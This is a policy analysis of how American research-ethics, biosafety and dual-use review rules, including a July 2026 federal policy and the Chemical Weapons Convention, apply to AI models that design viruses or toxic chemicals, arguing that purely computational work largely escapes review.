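Showing that people exposed to research risks are owed protection doesn't settle how much they are owed. In a case Fernandez Lynch described to the OHRP workshop, NIH asked a group of experts in 2017 whether it should fund a trial that would deliberately infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The group thought the volunteers' own risks were acceptable, given their consent and some precautions, but worried about sexual partners, fetuses and others in the community, because nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious. It wanted the risk to these people to be near zero, could not be sure that it was, and advised NIH not to go ahead at that time. The trial's expected value was also too low to justify the risk, since the vaccine's developers did not plan to wait for its results.

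The Zika case is the clearest example of experts recommending against a study mainly for the sake of people outside it. Fernandez Lynch nevertheless thought "near zero" was too strict, because it gave outsiders more protection than subjects enrolled without consent, for whom the usual limit is minimal risk. She also considered the standard from negligence law, which can allow a larger risk if it is reasonable. Recommendations for later COVID-19 infection studies were closer to the negligence standard, calling for risks to outsiders that were as low as possible, reasonable given the study's value and below an upper limit.

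All these standards work well enough when a study endangers a few people living nearby, but population risk is different, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### Two studies that each cost one expected death

Suppose a medical trial enrols 1,000 people, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying because of it. The expected number of deaths is one. The computational study imagined earlier had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an attack that killed a million people, so its expected number of deaths was also one.

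No board would approve the trial without discussion just because each participant will probably survive. Likewise, nobody who counts every death equally can dismiss the computational study merely because an attack is unlikely, since the expected number of deaths already accounts for that low probability. If expected deaths are the reason to review the trial, they are an equally good reason to review the computational study.

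The comparison proves only that, because the two studies differ in nearly every other way. In the trial, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%, but the chance that more than five die is less than one in a thousand. The computational study has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to any attack. Doctors can stop the trial if participants start to die, but no one can recall a model or a paper once other people have copied it.

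People also disagree about whether a million deaths in one disaster are worse than a million separate deaths. Those who think the single disaster is worse, perhaps because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments, will judge the computational study more dangerous than the other. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance, as others would, is harder to defend when many researchers do similar work. A thousand such studies a year would create about a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, although each committee would have seen only a tiny risk.

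The two studies differ most in the risk to each individual. A participant in the trial has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The computational study's one expected death is spread over eight billion people, so each person's risk is about one in eight billion. That is far below the ordinary dangers of a day, and the study would easily pass a minimal-risk test. A reform that only replaced "subjects" with "everyone" in the Common Rule could therefore miss the projects that worry biosecurity experts. Herington argued more generally at the OHRP workshop that the usual approach of assessing risk one person at a time ignores harm to populations.

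One could instead conclude that nobody facing a one-in-eight-billion risk has grounds for complaint. That is a fair criticism of the argument's fourth step if a claim to protection must belong to a particular person, but the expected death remains. The public's shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is a better basis for reviewing such studies, and it differs from the individual rights that IRBs were set up to protect.

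### A population cannot consent

Consent is much of what makes research on people morally acceptable. The trial in the example might be acceptable if its participants were seriously ill, understood the danger and wanted the treatment. According to Fernandez Lynch, the federal regulations set no upper limit on risk for subjects who consent. Nobody can ask eight billion people to consent to the risks of a genome model, so a critic may say that a system built around consent cannot protect them.

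But boards already review some research done without the subject's own consent. They can waive consent when a study carries no more than minimal risk. Surrogates can consent for people who are unable to decide, and a special exception covers some emergency research. The lack of consent in these cases is a reason for outside scrutiny. At the OHRP workshop, Shah said she saw no good moral distinction between third parties and research participants who do not consent.

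Finding a substitute for consent is harder. Fernandez Lynch suggested consulting the community that a study might affect. Hausman was sceptical, because some communities have no leaders or clear interests. Herington added that without clear political authority, nobody can legitimately decide for a community. These problems are worst when the community is the whole world, since a university committee has no mandate to accept a risk of pandemic for everybody.

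But the researcher has no such mandate either, and without a committee the researcher decides alone. Review improves on that, even if it falls short of consent. The committee's weak mandate is a better argument for having someone else set the limits than for doing without review. An elected government has a stronger claim than a university to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a committee could then apply that decision to individual projects.

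### The attacker is to blame

When a drug trial harms people, the harm comes from what the researchers do, whereas misuse involves someone else choosing to commit a crime. Shah suggested at the OHRP workshop that the legal idea of an "intervening cause", a person who acts between the first person and the one harmed, might help decide who is responsible. Most people would blame a murderer far more readily than they would blame the chemist whose paper the murderer had read.

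People can still have a duty to guard against harm that someone else would be to blame for. A pharmacist, for example, locks up dangerous drugs even though a thief would be to blame for stealing them. Research ethicists already reason this way about milder cases. Fernandez Lynch held that if infectious volunteers might walk out of a study, researchers must plan for that beforehand. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, said that when participants take medicine home, researchers should take precautions to keep it away from children.

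Neither example involves malice. A member of the workshop panel mentioned a closer case, Tarasoff, which clarified that professionals may have a duty to warn people when their work makes them aware of a threat. But a therapist in that position knows which patient is dangerous, while the developer of a design tool usually doesn't know of any particular attacker or victim. The developer therefore has a weaker duty to take sensible care over what to build and whom to give it to.

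Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on what researchers intended captures only a small part of responsibility, because risks also arise as research circulates and other people put it to new uses. This is a good answer to a scientist who says "I only wanted to cure disease", as the makers of the toxic-molecule model could truthfully have said. But if funders, journals and DNA suppliers share responsibility, the case for relying on a research committee is weaker, because one of them may be able to prevent the harm more easily or more reliably.

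SACHRP's test of causal proximity is a reasonable way to decide which harms an IRB should handle, but it gives little reason to think that remote harms matter less. A death is just as bad when many steps separate it from the research. Those steps should already lower the estimated probability of the harm, so a committee that also discounted the harm for being remote would be counting its remoteness twice.

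### The probabilities are guesses

The one-in-a-million chance in the example is invented, and no committee could get a reliable figure for a real project. A critic can reasonably ask how a committee could weigh an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Ethics committees don't treat ignorance of a risk as proof of safety. The experts on the Zika trial did not know how long volunteers could transmit the virus, and they counted that uncertainty against the trial. Australia's national guidelines, which SACHRP quotes, go further on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. An animal infection could pass to the patient and then to the public. The guidelines require ethics committees to consider how far the risks, including a possible catastrophe, are unknown, and whether the research should go ahead regardless.

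These precedents have limits. Researchers can test whether a volunteer is still infectious and monitor a transplant patient for years, but it is much harder to study the intentions of people who have not yet decided to attack anyone. If an unsupported worry were enough to stop a project, a committee could stop almost any project. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021) acknowledges that harms are hard to predict for most research, and that in this sense nearly all research could count as dual-use.

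At the OHRP workshop, Resnik proposed as safeguards that reviewers base their assessments on the best available evidence instead of gut feeling and that they decide similar cases similarly. Nir Eyal, who moderated a session, warned against creating "a whole draconic system" before there was enough evidence to know what was needed.

Stronger precautions should require better evidence. Leaving viruses that infect humans out of a model's training data, as Evo's developers did, may be worth doing across a wide range of risk estimates if it barely hinders the project. Refusing a project outright gives up all its potential benefits, so a committee would need much better grounds than a guess. Poor estimates therefore weaken the case for prohibition much more than the case for review.

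### Stopping research also costs lives

Research saves lives, so a committee that blocks it can cause the deaths of people who will never know the reason. Herington told the OHRP workshop that cancelling a study may simply move the risk to someone else. If officials reject a study involving deliberate infection as too dangerous, people with the disease may go on suffering because nobody learned what the study could have shown. Eyal asked whether researchers looking for an HIV cure could be too protective. If they restart patients' medication too readily, for example, the research might fail.

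This objection is correct but limited, and it applies to the computational study in the example. Suppose the study also has a 1% chance of leading to a medicine that saves 1,000 lives. It would then be expected to save ten lives and take one, so a committee that refused it would cause an expected net loss of nine lives.

A review committee can ask for safeguards instead of rejecting a project. Suppose a model is expected to save ten lives and to cause one death through an attack, and the committee persuades the researchers to check the identity of everyone who downloads it. If the checks halve the risk of an attack, they save half a life in expectation. But they may also put off some honest users. If that reduces the expected benefit by 5%, half a life is lost and the checks achieve nothing overall. If it reduces the benefit by only 1%, a tenth of a life is lost and the checks are worth having.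 With these numbers, a safeguard that halves the risk is justified only if it reduces the benefit by less than 5%. Stricter safeguards could be justified for a project with a smaller benefit or a greater danger.

The same calculation makes the present rule hard to defend on these grounds. Someone who argues that research saves lives appeals to the long-range effects of applying knowledge. Under the Common Rule, a board can weigh the importance of that knowledge, but under the clause it is supposed to ignore the corresponding dangers. A rule could exclude both as too speculative or include both, but counting only the benefits makes every dual-use project look better than it is.

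### Who should provide the protection?

The argument so far supports independent review of projects that could cause a catastrophe, but it does not show that an IRB should do the reviewing. Some of the firmest defenders of bystanders doubt that one should. Hausman told the OHRP workshop that he suspected IRBs would not do the job well. He said that they already have too much to do and would handle the task inconsistently, and that their members might confuse the principles that apply to subjects with those that apply to third parties. However, he had no obvious candidate for another institution that could do it.

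Kimmelman was more hopeful, but wanted boards to have a narrow task. A board would ask whether a study creates a risk for bystanders and whether some other body already manages that risk properly. It would examine the researchers' own plan only if no other body did. Daniel Nelson, who used to direct a human research office at the Environmental Protection Agency, raised a more basic difficulty. He had presented a series of studies that might affect third parties, and over half would not have counted as human-subjects research, so no IRB would have had authority over them.

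Waeiss and colleagues, who oppose expanding the IRB, also want communities at risk from research to have the power to protect their own interests. That standard is hard to meet when research could cause a pandemic, because nearly everyone is at risk.

Resnik's position suggests dividing review between ordinary and specialist ethics committees. At the workshop, he wanted consideration of third parties limited to identifiable people or groups, because anything wider begins to look like making public policy. Shah disagreed, since a volunteer can infect a stranger as easily as a spouse. For dual-use research, Resnik had already argued in 2010 that ethics committees with expertise in dual-use issues should evaluate projects before they begin. He acknowledged that institutions lacked such committees and called for their creation.

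These two views are compatible, because an ordinary IRB would protect subjects and the people near them, while a specialist committee would deal with dangers to the population. Resnik's proposal also addresses the complaint about competence better than expanding the remit of IRBs would, because the committee's members would know something about weapons, pathogens and how people misuse research. The proposal would not make the probabilities less uncertain or, by itself, give the committee a public mandate.

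*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), an article in the journal *Research Ethics*, describes scholarly agreement that everyone with a stake in such research has ethical responsibilities for it, though this doesn't show that anyone fulfils them. Earlier writers complained that there was no structured process for assessing the risks, and that scientists often lacked training in biosecurity and could not easily get the information needed to judge a project. They said less about whether it was wrong to carry on with the research in the meantime. If the argument for independent review is sound, good intentions are not enough to make a high-risk project acceptable, because the researchers have still acted as sole judges of a danger to other people.

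## Do American biosafety and dual-use committees cover AI research?

Biologists in the United States already have to submit some of their work for review of its dangers to the public. A university scientist who wants to insert new genes into a virus usually has to submit the plan to a biosafety committee. Since 2012, federal policy has added a separate review for experiments whose results someone might turn into a weapon. Neither review is limited to research on human subjects, so both can consider the risks to the population that an IRB leaves out. But both apply to work with a physical organism or toxin, and training an AI model on a computer involves neither.

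### Biosafety committees and the laboratory

Biosafety review grew out of a request in 1974, when several leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments, and NIH issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines still bind institutions that do this kind of research with NIH support. Each institution must register an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and report significant accidents within 30 days, as shown in a table that compares the guidelines with a proposed replacement (NIH, 2026). Since June 2025 the committees have also had to post their meeting minutes on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

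The guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that people have spliced together or made. When the Evo team built 285 AI-written virus genomes, it was working with synthetic DNA, the kind of material an IBC oversees. Training the model and generating the candidate genomes involved only sequences on a computer, which are not nucleic acids. The rules depend on the material being handled, so they apply equally to an automated laboratory.

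NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, sets out a broader draft policy that would replace the guidelines. It would cover organisms that cause human disease, even if unmodified, as well as toxins and prions. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. Institutions would have to report any release that could endanger the surrounding community.

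The draft nevertheless covers only biomedical research "in laboratory settings", which leaves out a model trained in a data centre. NIH asked for comments on inadvertent gaps in oversight until 19 October. The limit makes sense for a committee that works mainly through containment, training and accident reports, which would do little to control a file that anyone can copy. In the same document, NIH describes IBCs, IRBs and the committees for animal research as the three pillars of institutional oversight. Research on a genome model involves no human subjects, animals or biohazards, so none of the three would normally review it.

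### Dual-use review before 2024

Good containment does not stop someone from misusing a published result. In 2011, two groups of scientists altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which started an argument over whether journals should print the details. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the policy required a new review of research that made certain agents more lethal or more transmissible. Officials could respond with a plan to reduce the risk and, if that was not enough, classify the research or stop funding it.

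A second policy, in 2014, gave universities a role in oversight. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, federally funded scientists who worked with any of 15 listed pathogens had to alert their institutions to possible problems. The institution then had to evaluate the project and tell the government whether it agreed, or risk losing federal money. Under a 2017 framework, the funding department also had to review research that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

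Keeping the list to 15 pathogens made the work manageable. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research* said the government had checked a few hundred projects involving those pathogens and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention. But a list can only name known organisms, so it will not include a virus that an AI model has just designed.

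### Voluntary review under the 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the three earlier policies into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 covered work with a much longer list of agents and toxins than before, if the results could be misapplied with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work that experts would expect to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It was not limited to listed agents and included new pathogens made from harmless starting material.

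A panel in the funding department reviewed Category 2 projects. It had to find that the benefits to society justified the risks, that no safer method would be equally effective, and that the research was "ethically justifiable". The values it had to consider included beneficence, justice and respect for persons. These are the three principles of the Belmont Report, which were written to protect research subjects. So for a small class of laboratory experiments, the government had already accepted that people outside a study also deserve the protection of independent review based on those principles.

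The policy treated computational research differently. Section 6.2.2 encouraged institutions to oversee such research if it could produce models "directly enabling the design of" a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or of a novel biological agent or toxin. They would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether it should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and data responsibly. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research.

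In guidance published with the policy, the U.S. government gave the example of a tool designed to predict which genetic changes would help a dangerous pathogen spread or evade immunity. Researchers building such a tool could ask themselves the same questions that laboratory scientists had to answer, and could publish their work in full, in part or not at all. The government suggested that they consult their funding agency and their university's computer security staff, and acknowledged that best practices for the field were still being developed.

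The word "directly" was open to interpretation. A general chatbot that can explain virology would probably not have qualified. The original Evo models might not have either, since their developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The later study that retrained Evo 2 to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus comes much closer to the government's example. But even in a clear case, the institution could ignore the advice without penalty, because the same guidance stated that the policy "does not cover in silico research".

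### An order to start again

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which blamed the Biden administration for allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Universities had already prepared to follow that policy.

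The order also suspended some research in the meantime. An NIH notice from June 2025, quoted by the University of Maine, defined this research as work on "an infectious agent or toxin" that could cause disease by making the agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the order's measures but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. Several scientists complained that the order's wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

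OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the government published it on 28 July.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for DGOF research. To count, research must involve a biological agent and must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

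1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

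The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in agriculture. Work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, with similar consequences, is "potential DGOF research". An agency may still fund it, but only after a national review. A biological agent can be any harmful microorganism or infectious material, or a component of one. The definition includes toxins that organisms make but not synthetic chemicals such as nerve agents.

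The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a biological agent designed on a computer, if the work would meet either definition. Purely computational research, even to design new kinds of agent, is "not prohibited" unless an entity of concern (a country, institution or person on a government security list) takes part.

| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
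| Building a model or designing an agent on a computer | Voluntary review if the model could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent | Not prohibited unless an entity of concern is involved; no advice to review it |
| Making an agent that a model designed | Covered if the work fell into Category 1 or 2 | Covered if it is DGOF or potential DGOF research |
| How it identifies risky work | A list of agents with set outcomes, or enhanced pandemic potential | Seven outcomes for any biological agent, with serious consequences for society |
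| Most dangerous laboratory work | Could receive funding after departmental review | Cannot receive federal funding |
| Federal reviewers | Separate panels in agencies and departments | One body for the whole government |

The new policy is stricter on laboratory work than the 2024 policy it replaced and relies less on lists, so it works better for a virus nobody has seen before. It is less demanding on purely computational work because it omits the advice in section 6.2.2 of the old policy. That advice was weak, but it gave universities a reason to ask what a model might be used for.

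The single exception for computational work is the ban on research with entities of concern, which covers all life-sciences research, however harmless. The ban depends on who does the research and where, regardless of what a model can do. A federal agency therefore could not pay for a computational study of crop proteins in a listed country, but it could pay an American team for a model that designs human viruses.

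The policy does not explain why it treats computational work so lightly. It may do so because most AI designs never become working organisms, and because a review of every model trained on biological data would cover a great deal of ordinary science. Another possible reason is that the administration wants more of this science. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. Yet the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens.

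OSTP is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology, including in silico research. The policy gives the group no other task, no deadline and no power over any project. Nextgov overstates this role in describing the group as a new oversight body that will review the technology.

### How a project goes through review

The procedure resembles IRB review in places, but more of it takes place in Washington. The U.S. government sets out the following steps.

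1. **Attestation.** Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirms the answer in writing. The institution must attest that the answer is correct, and an official it has designated must certify the application.
2. **Local analysis.** If the project may meet either definition, the researcher works with the institutional review entity (IRE), a local committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. Together they write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the application goes in.
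3. **Agency check.** The funding agency reviews the attestations of all proposals it is thinking of funding and looks for risky projects that the researchers failed to identify. If it is interested in a potential DGOF project, it asks the researcher and the IRE for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. **National review.** The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal panel, studies these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. Emergencies and projects critical to national security can get a decision within 30. The agency then decides whether to pay.
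5. **Monitoring.** Once the work begins, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. They must halt the research if the danger grows. If it may have become DGOF research, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.
6. **Audit and penalties.** Each year the ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers answered no. A violation can cost an institution its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-sciences money.

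A false answer may also count as fraud, because the policy makes compliance a condition that matters to payment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that this could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception.

The IRE is weaker than an IRB. It can analyse a project and report its findings, but the policy gives it no explicit power to refuse one. Its members must not have conflicts of interest, yet it writes the assessment jointly with the researcher whose project it is assessing. An IRB must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, while an IRE is only encouraged to include local people, even though the risks it reviews fall on the public.

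Independent judgement therefore has to come mostly from the ITPRB. Its members must also be free of conflicts, but the funding agencies set it up and may include officials in it. Under the 2024 policy, officials reviewing Category 2 research had to work in offices that did not report directly to the head of the unit funding it. The July policy has no such rule. The ITPRB must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should help outsiders judge how independent it is.

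### Where a computational project would stop

Review of a project done entirely on a computer would probably end at the attestation. The policy counts bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, as life-sciences research, and institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must evaluate all their life-sciences research. Read literally, the policy requires a team training a genome model to check whether the model is DGOF research. But DGOF research must, by definition, be done "with a biological agent", and a file of sequences is not an organism, an infectious material or a part of either, so the team can truthfully answer no, however dangerous the model is.

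The policy probably does not require review of purely computational research, because the first of its two sentences on computers applies it to proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent. The words "not prohibited" could still leave room for review, since the policy also permits potential DGOF research, provided that the ITPRB reviews it first. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, takes the narrower view in its analysis of the policy. So does the Congressional Research Service, which also points out that the United States has no overarching biosafety law. Only the Federal Select Agent Program carries enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only certain agents and toxins.

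The narrow reading fits poorly with how the policy treats information. Researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a project, and the serious consequences that bring a project under the policy can include an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. Under the narrow reading, a laboratory that makes a flu virus more transmissible has to consider who might read the results, but a team whose model gives anyone who downloads it instructions for doing the same does not, because the team never handles a virus. If the concern is what people will do with the knowledge, whether a team handles a virus should not make that much difference.

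The policy can cover AI work when a project combines it with lab work. Suppose a federally funded group wants to train a model on viral sequences, have it design a new virus, then build and test the virus. Because the proposal includes plans to create an agent designed in silico, the whole plan goes to the IRE if the virus might have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences. The risk mitigation plan can then include cybersecurity, limits on sharing technology and advance notice to journals, which could protect the model as well as the virus.

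Suppose the group splits the work into two grants. The first pays for the model, which the researchers publish. The second pays to build the virus, and a committee sees the project only at that stage. The committee can still stop the group from making a virus that might escape, but it can no longer decide who gets the model. Other people may already have downloaded it, and someone who intends to misuse it will not apply for a federal grant or attest to anything.

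Reviewing the construction of a virus is therefore a reasonable way to prevent accidents, since a virus can't escape until somebody makes it, but it is a poor way to prevent misuse of the design. An attacker working in secret will not go before a committee that reviews grant applications. Attackers may be most likely to fail when making the virus, which is a good argument for controlling materials and equipment.

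The penalties may also shift research towards computers. A laboratory scientist who fails to recognise DGOF research can lose five years of funding, while a modeller faces almost no risk of a penalty under this policy. Replacing a dangerous experiment with a simulation makes an accident less likely, but it could make misuse more likely if the simulation produces a useful tool that anyone can copy.

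### Committees without AI specialists

When an AI-designed agent does come before these committees, they may struggle to judge it. IRE members need expertise in the life sciences, but none of them has to understand machine learning. The U.S. government lists more than a dozen fields of expertise for the ITPRB, from molecular biology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics, and the closest to AI is cybersecurity. The ITPRB may add other fields, and an IRE could appoint a biologist who also builds models, but neither has to. The 2024 policy did not list AI among its reviewers' fields either.

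The policy treats an outcome as a real possibility if people with relevant expertise think it has a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. A virologist can assess a plan involving a familiar virus by comparing it with earlier experiments, but when a virus has been designed by an AI model, a reviewer also needs to know how often that model's designs work.

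In the Evo experiment, about 6% of the 285 genomes the team built produced working viruses. Suppose that each of another model's designs had a 6% chance of giving a virus some dangerous trait. A reviewer who looked at one design might call that outcome unlikely. But if the team built 285 of them and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would produce the trait would be over 99.99%. The committee would have to judge the whole batch, and the policy does not tell it to. It would also have to ask how the 6% was estimated, since a model's past results with harmless viruses may not reliably predict its results with others.

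### Reactions to the July policy

Scientists disagreed mostly about the policy's effect on laboratories. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, said its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Others feared that vague language and long reviews would delay useful work, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

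Much of the vagueness comes from dropping the list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies, describes the change as a move to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. A scientist can quickly check whether a pathogen is on a list, but the potential consequences of research are open to argument. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for DGOF research, intended for use by both human experts and AI systems.

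In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson thought the flexibility was a strength, because no list can cover everything that research might produce. He noted that most of the seven outcomes go back to a 2004 National Academies report on how biotechnology might help terrorists. He was also satisfied with the passage on computers, and took the interagency group as a sign that the White House was paying attention to the subject.

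His confidence seems premature. Specialists discussed how to assess and oversee this kind of work before the policy came out, for instance at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), but the policy adopts no method for either. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* after the policy's release that dual-use policies should reflect the risks of AI while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses.

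### Deadlines and missing guidance

Guidance from the funding agencies could settle some of these questions. The policy gave them 90 days (until 18 October 2026) to set up the ITPRB and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage gives departments 180 days for their implementation guidance. The government also had until 17 November to list the entities of concern.

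It is unclear whether the agencies met the first two dates. On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days and did not mention computational research. The Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on AI and biosecurity on 16 November, four weeks after the ITPRB was due. The briefing covers the July policy and its passage on computers but mentions neither the ITPRB nor any agency guidance. This omission is weak evidence of a delay, because the briefing is short and the guidance was not due until the next day.

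A delay would affect laboratories far more than modellers. Research that NIH has identified as potential DGOF stays paused until both the guidance and the ITPRB are in place, and some of it has been on hold since 2025. Nobody has paused computational work, so a team can keep designing viruses on a computer even while the laboratory work to build them is paused.

By 16 January 2027, institutions must set up an IRE, train their researchers and write procedures for all the life-sciences research they conduct. If the agencies met their 17 November deadline for the guidance, institutions would have 60 days to act on it. The CITI Program has also found a contradiction over which institutions need an IRE. One passage requires one only at institutions whose federally funded research might be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-sciences funding. Under the second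 passage, a university whose only federal life-sciences grants pay for bioinformatics would have to create a committee that might never have a project to review.

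## Who reviews AI research on toxic chemicals?

The July 2026 policy does not cover synthetic chemicals, so an American chemist who wants to make a new nerve agent, or only design one on a computer, has no IRE to apply to. Chemistry has no close counterpart to the IBC either. US workplace safety rules require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to write a chemical hygiene plan, and some universities also have a chemical safety committee. These arrangements protect laboratory workers but make no one responsible for considering how others might use a published model.

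### Why chemistry took a different path

Biology's review committees began with scientists who worried about their own experiments, first with recombinant DNA and later with altered pathogens, whereas controls on chemistry began with concerns about weapons and factory safety. Governments had made chemical weapons by the tonne and wanted proof that their rivals were giving them up. In 1993 they began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, a disarmament treaty that now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. Plant safety rules developed separately after industrial accidents. The worst accident was in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

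Both sets of rules deal mainly with materials, quantities and buildings. That suits chemistry better than biology, because someone with a trace of a virus may be able to grow more of it, whereas anyone who wants more of a toxic chemical has to make or buy it.

| | Dangerous biology in the United States | Toxic chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA and altered pathogens | A disarmament treaty and accidents at chemical plants |
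| What brings work under the rules | The material used and the likely outcome of the experiment | The purpose of a chemical, its place on a list and the amount made |
| Who reviews a project's danger to the public | The IBC, the IRE and, for the riskiest work, the ITPRB | Usually nobody, though governments must approve some facilities |
| Work done only on a computer | Almost entirely outside review | Outside review |

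### A ban based on purpose

The treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies to any chemical, whether or not the treaty lists it, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*

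The treaty lists chemicals for governments and inspectors to monitor, in three groups called schedules. Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

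A molecule that an AI model has just designed can therefore fall under the ban without being on any schedule, since it is a chemical weapon if someone makes it to poison people. Some new molecules would already be on a schedule, because certain entries cover whole families of related chemicals, according to another OPCW guide. The treaty's members would have to agree on a new entry to add any of the others.

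Adding a chemical to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention can take years. In 2018 Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain, according to the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The attack broke the treaty even though the schedules did not yet include Novichoks. The entries covering them took effect in June 2020.

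The general purpose criterion is a good basis for prosecuting a poisoner but a poor one for reviewing honest research, because it tests the researcher's own intentions. The drug-discovery company whose model designed toxic molecules was doing research, which the treaty permits, and it made none of the molecules. A dual-use reviewer would have had to consider what other people might do with the model.

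### What the treaty leaves to laboratories

The OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* places the treaty's duties on governments. Each member must ensure that people on its territory make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and it must make violations a crime. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW, declare the relevant chemicals and plants every year, and let inspectors in. India's national authority (NACWC) notes in *Fundamental Provisions* that inspections can extend to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Members must do this without hampering economic development or the international exchange of scientific information.

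None of these duties requires a university to review a research project before it starts. The treaty comes closest in its rules on Schedule 1 chemicals, which are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. A facility that makes more than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs its government's approval. The treaty does not require a laboratory that makes less than that for those purposes to declare the work or admit inspectors, although its own government may have stricter rules.

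A hundred grams is trivial to an army, but a few milligrams of the most potent nerve agents can kill a person. The exemption shows that the treaty was designed largely to control military stockpiles, not individual scientists. An AI model contains no chemicals, so it can't reach any of these thresholds.

Toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, come under both chemical and biological rules. Ricin, from castor beans, is on Schedule 1, and the treaty against biological weapons covers it too. Under the July policy, a federally funded American scientist who planned to make ricin more dangerous could face a national review or a ban, while a colleague who planned an equally deadly synthetic poison would face neither. This difference is hard to defend on grounds of public safety. It is also hard to apply, because chemists can make many toxins without the organism, and the U.S. government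 does not define the "biologically derived" toxins that its policy covers.

### Voluntary codes

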